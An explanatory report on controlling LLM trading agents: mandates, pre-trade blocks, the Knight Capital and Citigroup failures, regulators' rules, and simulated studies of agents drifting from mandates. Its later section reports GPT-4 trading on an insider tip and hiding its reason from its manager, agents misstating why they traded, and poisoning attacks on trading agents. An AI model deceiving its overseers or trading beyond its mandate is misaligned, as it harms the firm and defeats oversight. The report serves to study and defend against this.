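# When a trading agent proposes orders outside its mandate: detection, incident response and the rules for promotion and withdrawal

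## What a trading agent's mandate is and where its orders are checked

A trading agent is software that reads market information, decides what to buy or sell, and produces orders. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. Some only suggest trades for a person to approve, while others send orders to the market themselves, in a few cases with real money. A firm limits an agent with a mandate, much as it limits a human trader. The mandate is a written, versioned statement of what the agent may trade, in what size, by what means and until when.

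The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body for wholesale markets, defines unauthorised trading in *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a draft statement of good practice. Authorised trading stays within a firm's approved activities, regulatory permissions, trading mandates and risk limits. All other trading is unauthorised, including accidents as well as fraud. This definition helps with software because a firm can call an agent's trade unauthorised without settling what the agent intended. FMSB released the final version in October 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *FMSB publishes final statement of good practice on unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025).

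In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, which oversees US brokers, Ruppert warns that AI agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". A computer can enforce only the written scope, and some of the hardest cases arise when the firm intended a narrower scope than it wrote.

### The example agent and the people around it

Take a fictional agent that buys shares for a $50 million book, meaning a pool of holdings that a firm manages as a unit. Its mandate has these terms:

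- It may buy only shares in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies.
- It may use only limit orders, which name the highest price the buyer will pay.
- No order may exceed $200,000.
- No company may make up more than 2% of the book, which is $1 million.
- It may not sell short (sell shares the book does not own) or trade options (contracts to buy or sell later at a set price).

The document also names the permitted venues, the trading hours, an expiry date and a purpose, which is to build a diversified, long-term holding of large American companies.

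A cautious firm would start this agent in shadow mode, where staff record and judge its proposals but never send them to the market. Once the agent has met stated conditions, promotion widens its limits or reduces the human approval it needs. Withdrawal reduces or removes its permission to trade.

Three groups, which banks call the three lines of defence, share the supervision. The trading desk runs the agent and answers for its trades. Independent risk and compliance staff help set the limits, monitor the desk and can challenge it. Internal audit later checks whether both did their work. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, the EU rules on algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, requires firms to separate the desk from its control functions so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Each year the risk function writes a report on the firm's algorithms, internal audit reviews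 it and senior management approves it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets independence fairly strictly. In a February 2026 briefing hosted by the Dutch regulator AFM, it said that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and that an IT department does not count either because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. By ESMA's reasoning, the engineers who built an LLM agent cannot serve as its independent check, even though they may be the only people who understand it well.

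### The path of one order

Suppose the agent decides to buy $190,000 of shares in one company. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) describes the loop behind such a decision: the agent takes in market data and news, retrieves what it stored from earlier sessions, reasons towards an action and turns that action into an order. Until that last step, there is no order to stop. The desk can switch the agent off, and it has probably copied the mandate into the agent's instructions. However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, concludes that rules in a prompt do not bind the order that follows.

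The agent's reasoning ends in a proposal, which is an order that nothing outside the agent has approved yet. Where the firm requires human approval, a trader on the desk can refuse the proposal. This step has some legal significance because the testing requirements in RTS 6 do not cover an algorithm that only makes investment decisions and leaves people to execute them by hand. A proposal with fixed fields for the share, side, quantity and price is also easier to test than a paragraph of text.

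The proposal then goes to the pre-trade check, a test outside the agent that accepts or rejects it before it reaches the market. The check can apply a hard block, which the person or agent placing the order cannot override, or a soft block, which is a warning they can override.

Firms sometimes release an order that a hard block has stopped. RTS 6 allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA adds that a trader may not avoid the block by splitting the order, and that a limit the desk can lift by itself is not a hard block.

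Soft blocks are weaker, and FMSB does not count them as controls. ESMA recommends that they require some effort from the trader, such as retyping the order details. That slows a person down and may make them think. A software agent can retype the details almost effortlessly, so a soft block on its order is of little use unless the warning goes to a human.

An accepted order goes to the broker, which runs its own tests. Under RTS 6, a broker that lets clients send orders to an exchange under its trading code must have controls that are separate from the client's and whose settings only the broker may change. The US market access rule places a similar duty on brokers there. The exchange then applies its own limits. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), written by a trade association for futures markets, explains why the firm, the broker and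 the exchange all run the same test. A trading firm's cap on order size reflects its own appetite for risk. The broker's cap reflects its review of the customer, and the exchange's cap protects the market from orders too large for it to absorb.

For most terms of a mandate, the firm's own pre-trade check is the last automated check that will reject an order that breaks them. Unless the firm has asked the broker to enforce particular terms, neither the broker nor the exchange has any reason to reject a $190,000 order in a company that left the S&P 500 last week.

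If the order is waiting unfilled at the exchange, people can still cancel it. A kill function stops new orders and cancels open ones for an agent, a desk or the whole firm. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm produced each one. Without knowing this, a firm could not stop one agent and leave the rest running. FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to use the kill function, and that a trader should not be able to reverse a broker's decision to use it. FIA also regards the kill function as a last resort.

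Once the order fills, the firm has far fewer options. Exchanges can adjust or cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices, within a time limit, but FIA's stated aim is that trades should stand. A purchase outside the mandate at a fair market price would not qualify, so the firm would own the shares and have to decide what to do with them.

The last stage is reconciliation, in which the firm compares its own records with those of the broker and the exchange. Many exchanges supply a "drop copy", a near-real-time report of a firm's activity, for this purpose. Ren and colleagues give a fictional case in which an agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Reconciliation comes too late to stop the order that caused the gap, but the desk or the risk staff can and should halt the next one, because a check based on a wrong holding produces wrong results. Surveillance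 alerts also come too late to stop an order, since they are raised by examining orders and trades after submission.

### Ways a proposal can leave the mandate

FMSB advises firms to set authorisations by product, venue, trading channel, legal entity and several other attributes. Eight classes are enough for the example agent.

| Class | Example | What the test needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | Shares in a company that has left the S&P 500, or an option on one still in it | A current list of permitted securities |
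| Order size | An order for $230,000 | Quantity multiplied by limit price |
| Total position | A purchase that takes one company above $1 million | Holdings, unfilled orders and the proposal |
| Direction or structure | A short sale, or a market order with no price limit | The order's fields and current holdings |
| Venue | An order sent to an unlisted venue | The list of permitted venues |
| Time | An order outside permitted hours | A reliable clock |
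| Expired authority | An order under a mandate that lapsed yesterday | A register of mandate versions and dates |
| Purpose | A $150,000 purchase on a takeover rumour | Human judgement |

A machine can test the first seven exactly, provided its inputs are right and the mandate is precise. Either condition can easily fail. The S&P 500 changes its members, so a list that was correct in March may be wrong in June. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two share classes in the index, and a check that tracks each class separately would let the agent hold $1 million of each. The mandate must also specify whether 2% means 2% of today's book or of the original $50 million, and what happens when a rising share price carries a holding over the limit without any order. Structure can also require judgement when several orders that are harmless separately combine into a position the firm never meant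 to allow.

Numerical tests can't check purpose. The takeover purchase passes all of them, so a person has to decide whether it belongs in a diversified long-term book. The agent will usually give a reason, but Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own account last as evidence, because agents in several studies misstated why they had traded. A reviewer would do better to look at the pattern of orders over days or weeks.

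FMSB's advice on blocks fits this division reasonably well. It suggests hard blocks where a trade is almost certainly unauthorised or the consequences would be serious, and soft blocks where the case needs judgement. For an agent, a soft block should hold the proposal until a person has looked at it.

### Six orders of $190,000

Orders that are each acceptable can together break the limit on total position. Suppose the book owns no shares in a company, and the agent proposes to buy $190,000 of them six times in one morning. A check on order size alone accepts all six, because each is below the $200,000 cap. The first five orders bring the position to $950,000, and the sixth takes it to $1.14 million, which is $140,000 over the limit.

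Adding a test of current holdings may not help. If the first five orders are still waiting at the exchange, the book holds nothing, and the sixth looks like a first purchase. FIA therefore tells firms to count working orders, those sent but not yet filled, along with the position. The correct test for a purchase is

value of shares held + value of unfilled buy orders + value of the proposal ≤ $1,000,000.

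After five orders, the left side for the sixth would be 0 + $950,000 + $190,000 = $1,140,000, so the check rejects it whether or not the first five have filled. This sum is reliable for limit orders because the limit price caps what each purchase can cost.

The check can still fail if the agent submits all six proposals at once. If the check tests each before recording the others, all six pass. RTS 6 requires firms to immediately include every order sent to a venue in the calculation of their order limits. For this agent, the check should reserve room under the position limit for each order it accepts before testing the next.

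In Europe, ESMA already expects firms to check the total as well as the individual pieces when an algorithm splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The example agent, however, might never declare a parent order. It might make the same decision six times, having lost track of the first five. The position limit catches that. A throttle, which RTS 6 also requires, might catch it too, by shutting the strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on.

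### Why a rejected proposal matters

Suppose the check rejects the sixth order. It returns a reason code, a fixed label for the rule the proposal broke, in this case the position limit. The event is a near miss, meaning that the firm stopped an out-of-mandate proposal before it reached the market. The firm has lost nothing, and a busy desk could fairly say that the check did its job.

But whatever caused the agent to propose the order is still there. The agent may have lost track of its earlier orders, or a delayed data feed may have shown none of the five purchases. Or the mandate may be out of date. If the book has grown to $60 million and the firm meant the limit to be 2% of its current value, the limit should be $1.2 million and the order was reasonable. The firm should raise the limit only in that last case. If a delayed feed isn't fixed, it can also lead the agent to make bad trades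 that break no rule, and pre-trade checks won't stop those.

FMSB says firms should monitor near breaches of risk limits as well as actual ones. ESMA expects firms to count how often their controls trigger and to have written procedures for follow-up, including when blocks trigger repeatedly. For an agent, those procedures belong in a runbook, which sets out who does what in an incident, in what order and within what time.

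Waiting for a loss is a poor substitute for checking a trading agent's orders. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, an experiment cited by Ren and colleagues, attackers changed the decisions of trading agents. The median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigated only its losses would have missed many of the compromised decisions.

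## Ignored alerts and overridden warnings at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Staff at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022 received warnings about faulty orders before most of the damage occurred, but did not act on them in time. Knight's orders came from conventional software running obsolete code, and Citigroup's came from a trader who typed a number into the wrong box, so neither failure involved a modern AI agent. The cases are still useful to a firm with an LLM agent because regulators examined the blocks, warnings and monitoring around the orders, and a firm would put much the same controls around an agent. Neither case shows how often an agent would propose a bad order, or why.

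### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The software at fault was a router called SMARS, which received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order had filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, if switched on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent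 order had filled.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated it. Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one, and on that server the flag still activated Power Peg. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required such a check.

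The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. As the router processed customers' orders for early trading, an internal system began to email a group of Knight staff. The emails identified the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they arrived, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening. Like a pre-trade check's reason codes, they were specific and prompt, but nobody at Knight was responsible for acting on them.

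Over about 45 minutes, 212 small retail orders activated Power Peg, and the router responded with millions of child orders. These led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. The average rate was roughly 1,500 executions a second, too fast for anyone to review them one by one. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

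Technology staff meanwhile looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so more incoming orders activated Power Peg and the problem spread. Staff had undone the latest change, which is often a sensible first response to a software fault, before they had found the cause and while the router was still connected to the market.

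When the orders stopped, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires

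Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and which was meant to prevent this. In the release explaining the rule, the SEC (2010) gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, whether they trade their own money or a customer's. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent:

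- orders that would take the broker or any one customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders
- orders that break a legal requirement applying before entry, or that are for securities the broker or customer may not trade
- use of the trading systems by unauthorised people.

These controls must work before the order reaches the market, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the safeguards. This ended "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reached an exchange without the broker checking them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

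For the example agent, the rule applies to the broker that carries its orders. It does not require the broker to enforce the agent's mandate, so the firm still has to do that through its own pre-trade check.

### The controls Knight lacked

Knight had controls at earlier points in an order's path, but the SEC found serious gaps at and after the router, and in the procedures for the staff who ran it.

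| Missing control | Effect on 1 August |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | 212 orders became millions without triggering a stop |
| A procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally | The router kept sending orders for about 45 minutes |
| Firm-wide capital limits linked to order entry | Orders continued as positions grew into the billions |
| Automatic alerts about the firm's exposure | Staff had to watch a screen and know the limits themselves |
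| A second check of new software installations | Nobody noticed the missed server |
| Guidance for staff during an incident | Technology staff tried fixes on a live system |

Knight's unwanted trades went into what it called the 33 Account, which held positions from executions that Knight could not match to an open customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop orders. Judging by its final positions, Knight was adding about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately.

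Senior staff saw a large position building in the account at the opening. Their monitoring screen showed positions only after trades had executed, did not display the limits and lagged when volumes were high. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which source a position had come from. A firm that mixes an agent's trades with those of other strategies would have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to give each agent its own account or identifier.

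Knight's other limits also had gaps. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders, the same weakness that let through the example agent's sixth purchase. A price control kept orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. One trading group had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight knew how to build such a control but had not applied it to the router.

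The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident. It said Knight needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a faulty system. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, but an employee without written authority may well hesitate to disconnect a major router, because doing so leaves customers' orders unfilled.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. When it assessed its compliance with the new rule, its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.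 Reviewers who assessed an agent this way would confirm that the order-size check rejects a $230,000 order, without considering what happens if the agent sends six orders of $190,000.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's London-based broker. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, describes the day in detail. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, also recounts earlier problems.

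On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order-entry system, which had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created instructions to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

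The trader checked the size, but in a field that was wrong. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling through the list. The basket had also triggered a $100 million soft block on its total value. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the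 total.

A second window then showed the 291 remaining orders and their combined value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", even though the window showed the total accurately in a short table and it was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. This is probably the most worrying detail for a firm that relies on human approval.

The orders then passed to an algorithm that divided them into smaller sales to be made over the rest of the day. The FCA gives these rounded figures for what happened to the basket:

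| What happened | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to execute until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, which was only about 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4% from its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen for another reason and saw a large and growing negative position that should have been positive. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

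Two monitoring teams could have stopped the sales sooner. One was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. Within six seconds that desk received 284 alerts on its screen, one for each order above $25 million, and escalated none of them. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

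### The limits Citigroup already had elsewhere

The FCA identified the main missing control as a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. Its limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident, and it would have cancelled the whole basket. Another hard block, which rejected any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, would also have stopped everything, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed the execution algorithms.

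A third control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders that day.

Citigroup had also received warnings about the pop-ups. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in August 2020 internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders were right to override soft blocks in this order-entry system. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to signal a real fault, a software update that had put price limits on the wrong orders. The loss was minor, and the trader said that traders saw the pop-up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Eighteen months later, a trader on that desk dismissed the 711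 warnings.

In May 2021 a Citigroup router sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, more than a million in all, before staff stopped it. A software bug had disabled the control on duplicate orders four months earlier, and the exchange noticed the problem first. The failure closely resembled Knight's nine years earlier. The regulator also found that Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed a trade through all of them. A firm testing an agent should send trial orders along the whole path, from the proposal to the broker's connection, with a data feed switched off in some tests.

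The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut its limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit was still about 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. A busy desk's limits must allow for its largest legitimate trades, so stopping a mistaken $1 billion basket might still depend on a person heeding a warning. An agent with a narrow mandate can have much tighter limits. If the example agent confused dollars with shares and proposed to buy 190,000 shares at $100 each, a $200,000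 hard block would reject the $19 million order.

### Approving an agent's proposals

The Citigroup trader was confirming an order they had entered themselves, with $58 million already in mind. A person approving an agent's proposal is seeing the order for the first time, which may help them notice an absurd figure, but they also haven't worked out what the order should be. If the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, they may end up comparing the agent's figures with each other.

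The approval screen should therefore take its figures from the order and the firm's records. For the example agent's sixth purchase, it might show side by side an order of $190,000, a resulting position of $1.14 million and a limit of $1 million. If a price or holding is missing, the system should reject the proposal and show which is missing. Citigroup's system instead used −1 for the missing price, and the result happened to look right.

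The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override the warnings without scrolling through them. Forced scrolling would probably have helped only a little, because people can scroll through 40 screens without reading them. A single line showing the basket's value of $444 billion against a warning level of $100 million would have been harder to miss. Even that might have failed, because the trader approved the $196 billion total in the second window, so a firm needs a hard block for errors of this size.

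Citigroup also let the rest of a basket proceed after rejecting part of it. Hard blocks had stopped 58 of the 349 orders because each was worth more than $2 billion or exceeded 200 million shares. The other 291 came from the same entry, so the blocks were strong evidence that something was wrong with them too. If an agent submits several proposals together and a hard block stops one, the firm should hold the others until someone has found out why.

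Frequent false warnings are a harder problem, because a trader who has closed the same pop-up many times without consequence has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Telling people to be more careful is unlikely to change this for long. The firm can record how often each warning appears, how often the approver overrides it and how long they take to decide. If the example desk's approver overrides one warning 49 times out of 50, usually within two seconds, the firm should move the threshold, turn the warning into a hard block or remove it. It could also place a few deliberately faulty proposals in the queue, with no route to the market, to see whether the approver catches them.

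Approval also works only if the approver has time to examine each order. Nobody could have approved Knight's orders at 1,500 executions a second, and a much slower agent could still overwhelm one person. The desk should decide in advance how many proposals an approver can properly examine in an hour, and make the rest wait.

### ESMA on blocks and who may change limits

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives regulators' current view of these controls. It isn't binding, but national regulators may use it when they inspect firms. It grew out of a review that followed "the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics". Citigroup's orders had reached exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, among other countries. The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that practices often differed and were not always robust.

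ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory for firms engaged in algorithmic trading and strongly recommends soft blocks. Hard blocks should cover an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages a firm sends and the repeated execution of a strategy. Soft blocks should use the same measures with lower thresholds, so that traders get a warning before they reach the limit. Citigroup had a soft block on a basket's total value but no hard block, so no further limit on the total applied once a trader dismissed the warning.

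ESMA also wants soft warnings to reach both the trader and the staff monitoring trading in real time before the order is sent. Several warnings together should prompt those staff to look for unusual activity. If Citigroup had done this, a second person would have received the roughly 650 soft warnings that the trader dismissed with one click.

The trading, risk and compliance functions should set the limits together, with support from IT. The desk may not lift a hard block by itself, so overriding one first requires a thorough review of its settings, and any change to those settings should involve risk and compliance. ESMA is less strict about soft blocks: ideally risk and compliance help set these too, but a firm may let the desk or individual traders set them if it trains those staff.

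Citigroup's record shows why a firm has to enforce such a policy as well as write it down. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on maximum value about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval its policy required. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval, and the system evidently let them make the changes without it.

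A firm should put an LLM agent's hard limits in the pre-trade check and give the agent no permission to edit them, because a prompt does not bind the agent's orders. ESMA suggests writing hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible, which is sensible for conventional software but does not suit an LLM agent well. Elsewhere in the briefing, ESMA tells firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they design their checks.

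ESMA regards trading as algorithmic if software sets an order's price, quantity or timing, even when a trader must authorise every order, so human approval does not exempt a firm from these rules. The example firm would probably not qualify for the testing exemption for algorithms whose decisions people carry out by hand, because its approver accepts an order that the agent has already filled in.

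ESMA expects firms to recalibrate their checks periodically and to retest them after a major change in market conditions or any event suggesting that they may not work as designed. Citigroup's 15% price threshold shows that a temporary setting can stay in place after the reason for it has gone. If the example desk wants to raise the position limit from $1 million to $1.2 million for a month, risk and compliance should agree and someone outside the desk should make the change. The new limit should have an expiry date, after which it returns to $1 million unless risk and compliance renew it.

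## Simulated agents that depart from their mandates

The failures at Knight and Citigroup do not show how often an LLM agent would propose an order outside its mandate. Researchers have started to measure this by letting agents trade with pretend money, in invented markets or at real prices. Agents strayed often in three of four studies from June to November 2026 and followed a simple rule well in the fourth. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers wrote the rules and what they counted as a departure.

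In the best-known early case, from 2023, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio under pressure to perform and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The researchers had told GPT-4 that management disapproved of insider trading, but it usually traded on the tip, and when it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager.

### Three kinds of trader in an invented market

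In *FINPERSONA-BENCH*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to a trading style over 200 simulated trading days. Their market contains a single share. A program generates the share's fundamental value and its price, which can move away from that value. The agent never sees the fundamental value, but the researchers know it, so they can tell whether a purchase was cheap or expensive, which nobody can do with certainty for a real share. The agent starts with $10,000. Each day it receives the price, some indicators and a news score, and replies with buy, sell or hold and an amount.

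The market comes in three versions. In the flat version, the price fluctuates around the value and there is little reason to trade. In the crash, the price drops below the value, which has also been falling. In the bubble, the price rises far above the value.

The agents also come in three versions, based on personality types from the Myers-Briggs test: a cautious investor who protects capital, a balanced strategist and an aggressive trader who pursues growth. Combining 18 models, three profiles and five random versions of each market gives 270 pairs of agents to compare per market. Both agents in a pair received their profile in their standing instructions, but only one also received a short reminder of its mandate after each day's market data.

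For the flat market, the researchers set a target for the share of the portfolio in cash: 100% for the cautious profile, 50% for the balanced one and 20% for the aggressive one. The adherence score is the average distance from that target:

adherence score = average over all days of |actual cash share − target cash share|.

A lower score is better. A cautious agent that keeps 60% in cash every day scores 0.40.

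Agents without reminders held 35.6% in cash on average, and agents with reminders held 49.4%. The three targets average 56.7%, so the reminders closed about two-thirds of the gap in average cash. The adherence score improved by only about an eighth, from 0.391 to 0.342. These averages combine opposite effects. Reminders brought cautious agents closer to their target in 17 of the 18 models, but pushed aggressive agents further from theirs in 16. They brought balanced agents closer in 11.

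The wording of the aggressive reminder probably explains the harm. It told the agent to buy if the trend was up, sell if the trend broke and "CHASE THE BIG WINS". In a market without a trend, an agent that follows this reminder will trade on noise. A firm that wants to correct an agent by repeating its instructions should first check what behaviour those instructions encourage.

In the crash, the largest fall from a peak averaged 26.2% for agents without reminders and 22.9% for agents with them. The gap widened during the simulation and was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter as in the first. Reminders reduced the fall for 12 of the 18 models and increased it for the other six, including three of OpenAI's small "mini" models. In the bubble, agents without reminders scored better, but that score measures whether they bought below fundamental value and sold above it, which depends more on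 judgement than on obedience.

### Gradual drift and its possible causes

Safder and colleagues attribute these results to what they call mandate salience decay, in which instructions lose influence as market data accumulate in the model's input. Their evidence that drift occurred is stronger than their evidence for this explanation. Whatever its cause, gradual drift is hard for a firm to detect because an agent can move far from its mandate without any single order looking wrong.

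The paper describes the agent without reminders as stateless. Each day the model receives its standing instructions and that day's data, but nothing from earlier days. If so, the instructions can't get lost in an accumulating body of text. But the portfolio carries over from day to day. An agent that puts 1% of its remaining cash into shares every day will go from 100% cash to about 13% after 200 days, even though it is as cautious at the end as it was on day one.

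The widening gap in the crash could arise in a similar way. Suppose one agent starts with 60% of its money in shares, another starts with 50%, and neither trades again. When the price has fallen 5%, they have lost 3% and 2.5%, a gap of half a point. When it has fallen 22%, they have lost 13.2% and 11%, and the gap is 2.2 points, or 4.4 times as large. A fixed difference in risk tolerance would therefore produce a widening gap in a falling market, although Safder and colleagues argue that the gap would be constant.

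The daily reminders may also have given the agents new instructions. According to the appendix, the standing prompt contained a long personality description and a few lines on trading style, while the short mandate was listed separately as the text of the reminder. If so, the agents in the comparison group never saw the line about chasing big wins, and the experiment partly compares a stronger instruction with a weaker one. In a control test, an irrelevant legal notice in the reminder's place hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour, so the reminder's content mattered and not just its position.

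A firm's remedy depends on the cause of the drift. Repeating the mandate might help if the instructions lose their influence on the agent over time, but it will not help much if the agent has a steady habit that adds up to a large position. An alarm that compares the whole portfolio with the mandate should catch the drift in both cases.

### Breach of mandate or difference of style

None of the profile texts includes a cash target. The cautious agent's profile lists a "Very Low" appetite for risk and a preference for index funds, bonds and solid industry leaders. Its reminder is to protect its capital and buy options as insurance, but this market has no options. The researchers then score it against a target of 100% cash. A sensible person with the same instructions might well put 40% in the only share available and not expect this to count as a violation.

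In a smaller experiment in the flat market, Safder and colleagues replaced the personality text with two sentences that stated the cash target and a general attitude to risk. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every cautious agent met its target exactly, with or without reminders. The contrast was clearest for Sonnet, which had held only about 10% in cash with the personality text and about 27% when daily reminders were added, but held 100% when the prompt stated the target.

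This is weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, because an agent that starts in cash can meet a 100% cash target by doing nothing. The aggressive target of 20% cash is harder to meet, because the agent has to invest and then stop. At that target, the number removed most of the harm that reminders had done to Sonnet, and reminders helped it slightly.

Most of the distance that FinPersona-Bench measures is therefore better described as a difference in style. Two human managers whose client had asked them to be careful could easily differ by 40 percentage points in the share of the portfolio they held in cash. A target that exists only in a researcher's scoring program is not part of any approved mandate, so missing it would not be unauthorised trading in FMSB's sense.

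Style doesn't explain every departure, though. An agent with a very low appetite for risk that keeps 90% of its money in one share has departed from the purpose of its mandate, and most clients would say so. But a pre-trade check would have no numerical limit to test its orders against.

The example agent's mandate combines a numerical limit, 2% on one company, with a description, "diversified, long-term", that different models may read quite differently. If the desk wants the agent to keep at least 10% of the book in cash, or to hold shares for at least three months, it should write that into the mandate. The risk staff can then treat a departure as a breach without arguing about what the firm meant.

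### Broken rules that were in the prompt

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, avoided the question of style by using rules that a program can test. They first posted the work in August 2026 and ran it on newer models between 29 September and 2 October. Their main idea is to keep four records apart:

- the agent's stated reasoning, including any claim that its order complies
- the order it attempted
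- the decision of a rule engine outside the agent, which accepts or rejects the order
- the evidence available to a separate monitor, and the monitor's verdict.

Each session lasts ten days, with three decisions a day, one share and $100,000. The prompt states the market's rules, the price, the agent's cash and its holdings every time, so the agent doesn't have to remember the rules. There are five sets of rules: simplified versions of those in the United States, mainland China and Hong Kong, one lax set and one strict set. The price jumps by about 15% on day four and falls by about the same on day seven, which makes limits on daily price moves relevant. If the engine rejects an order, the portfolio stays as it was, so a firm would call the rejection a near miss.

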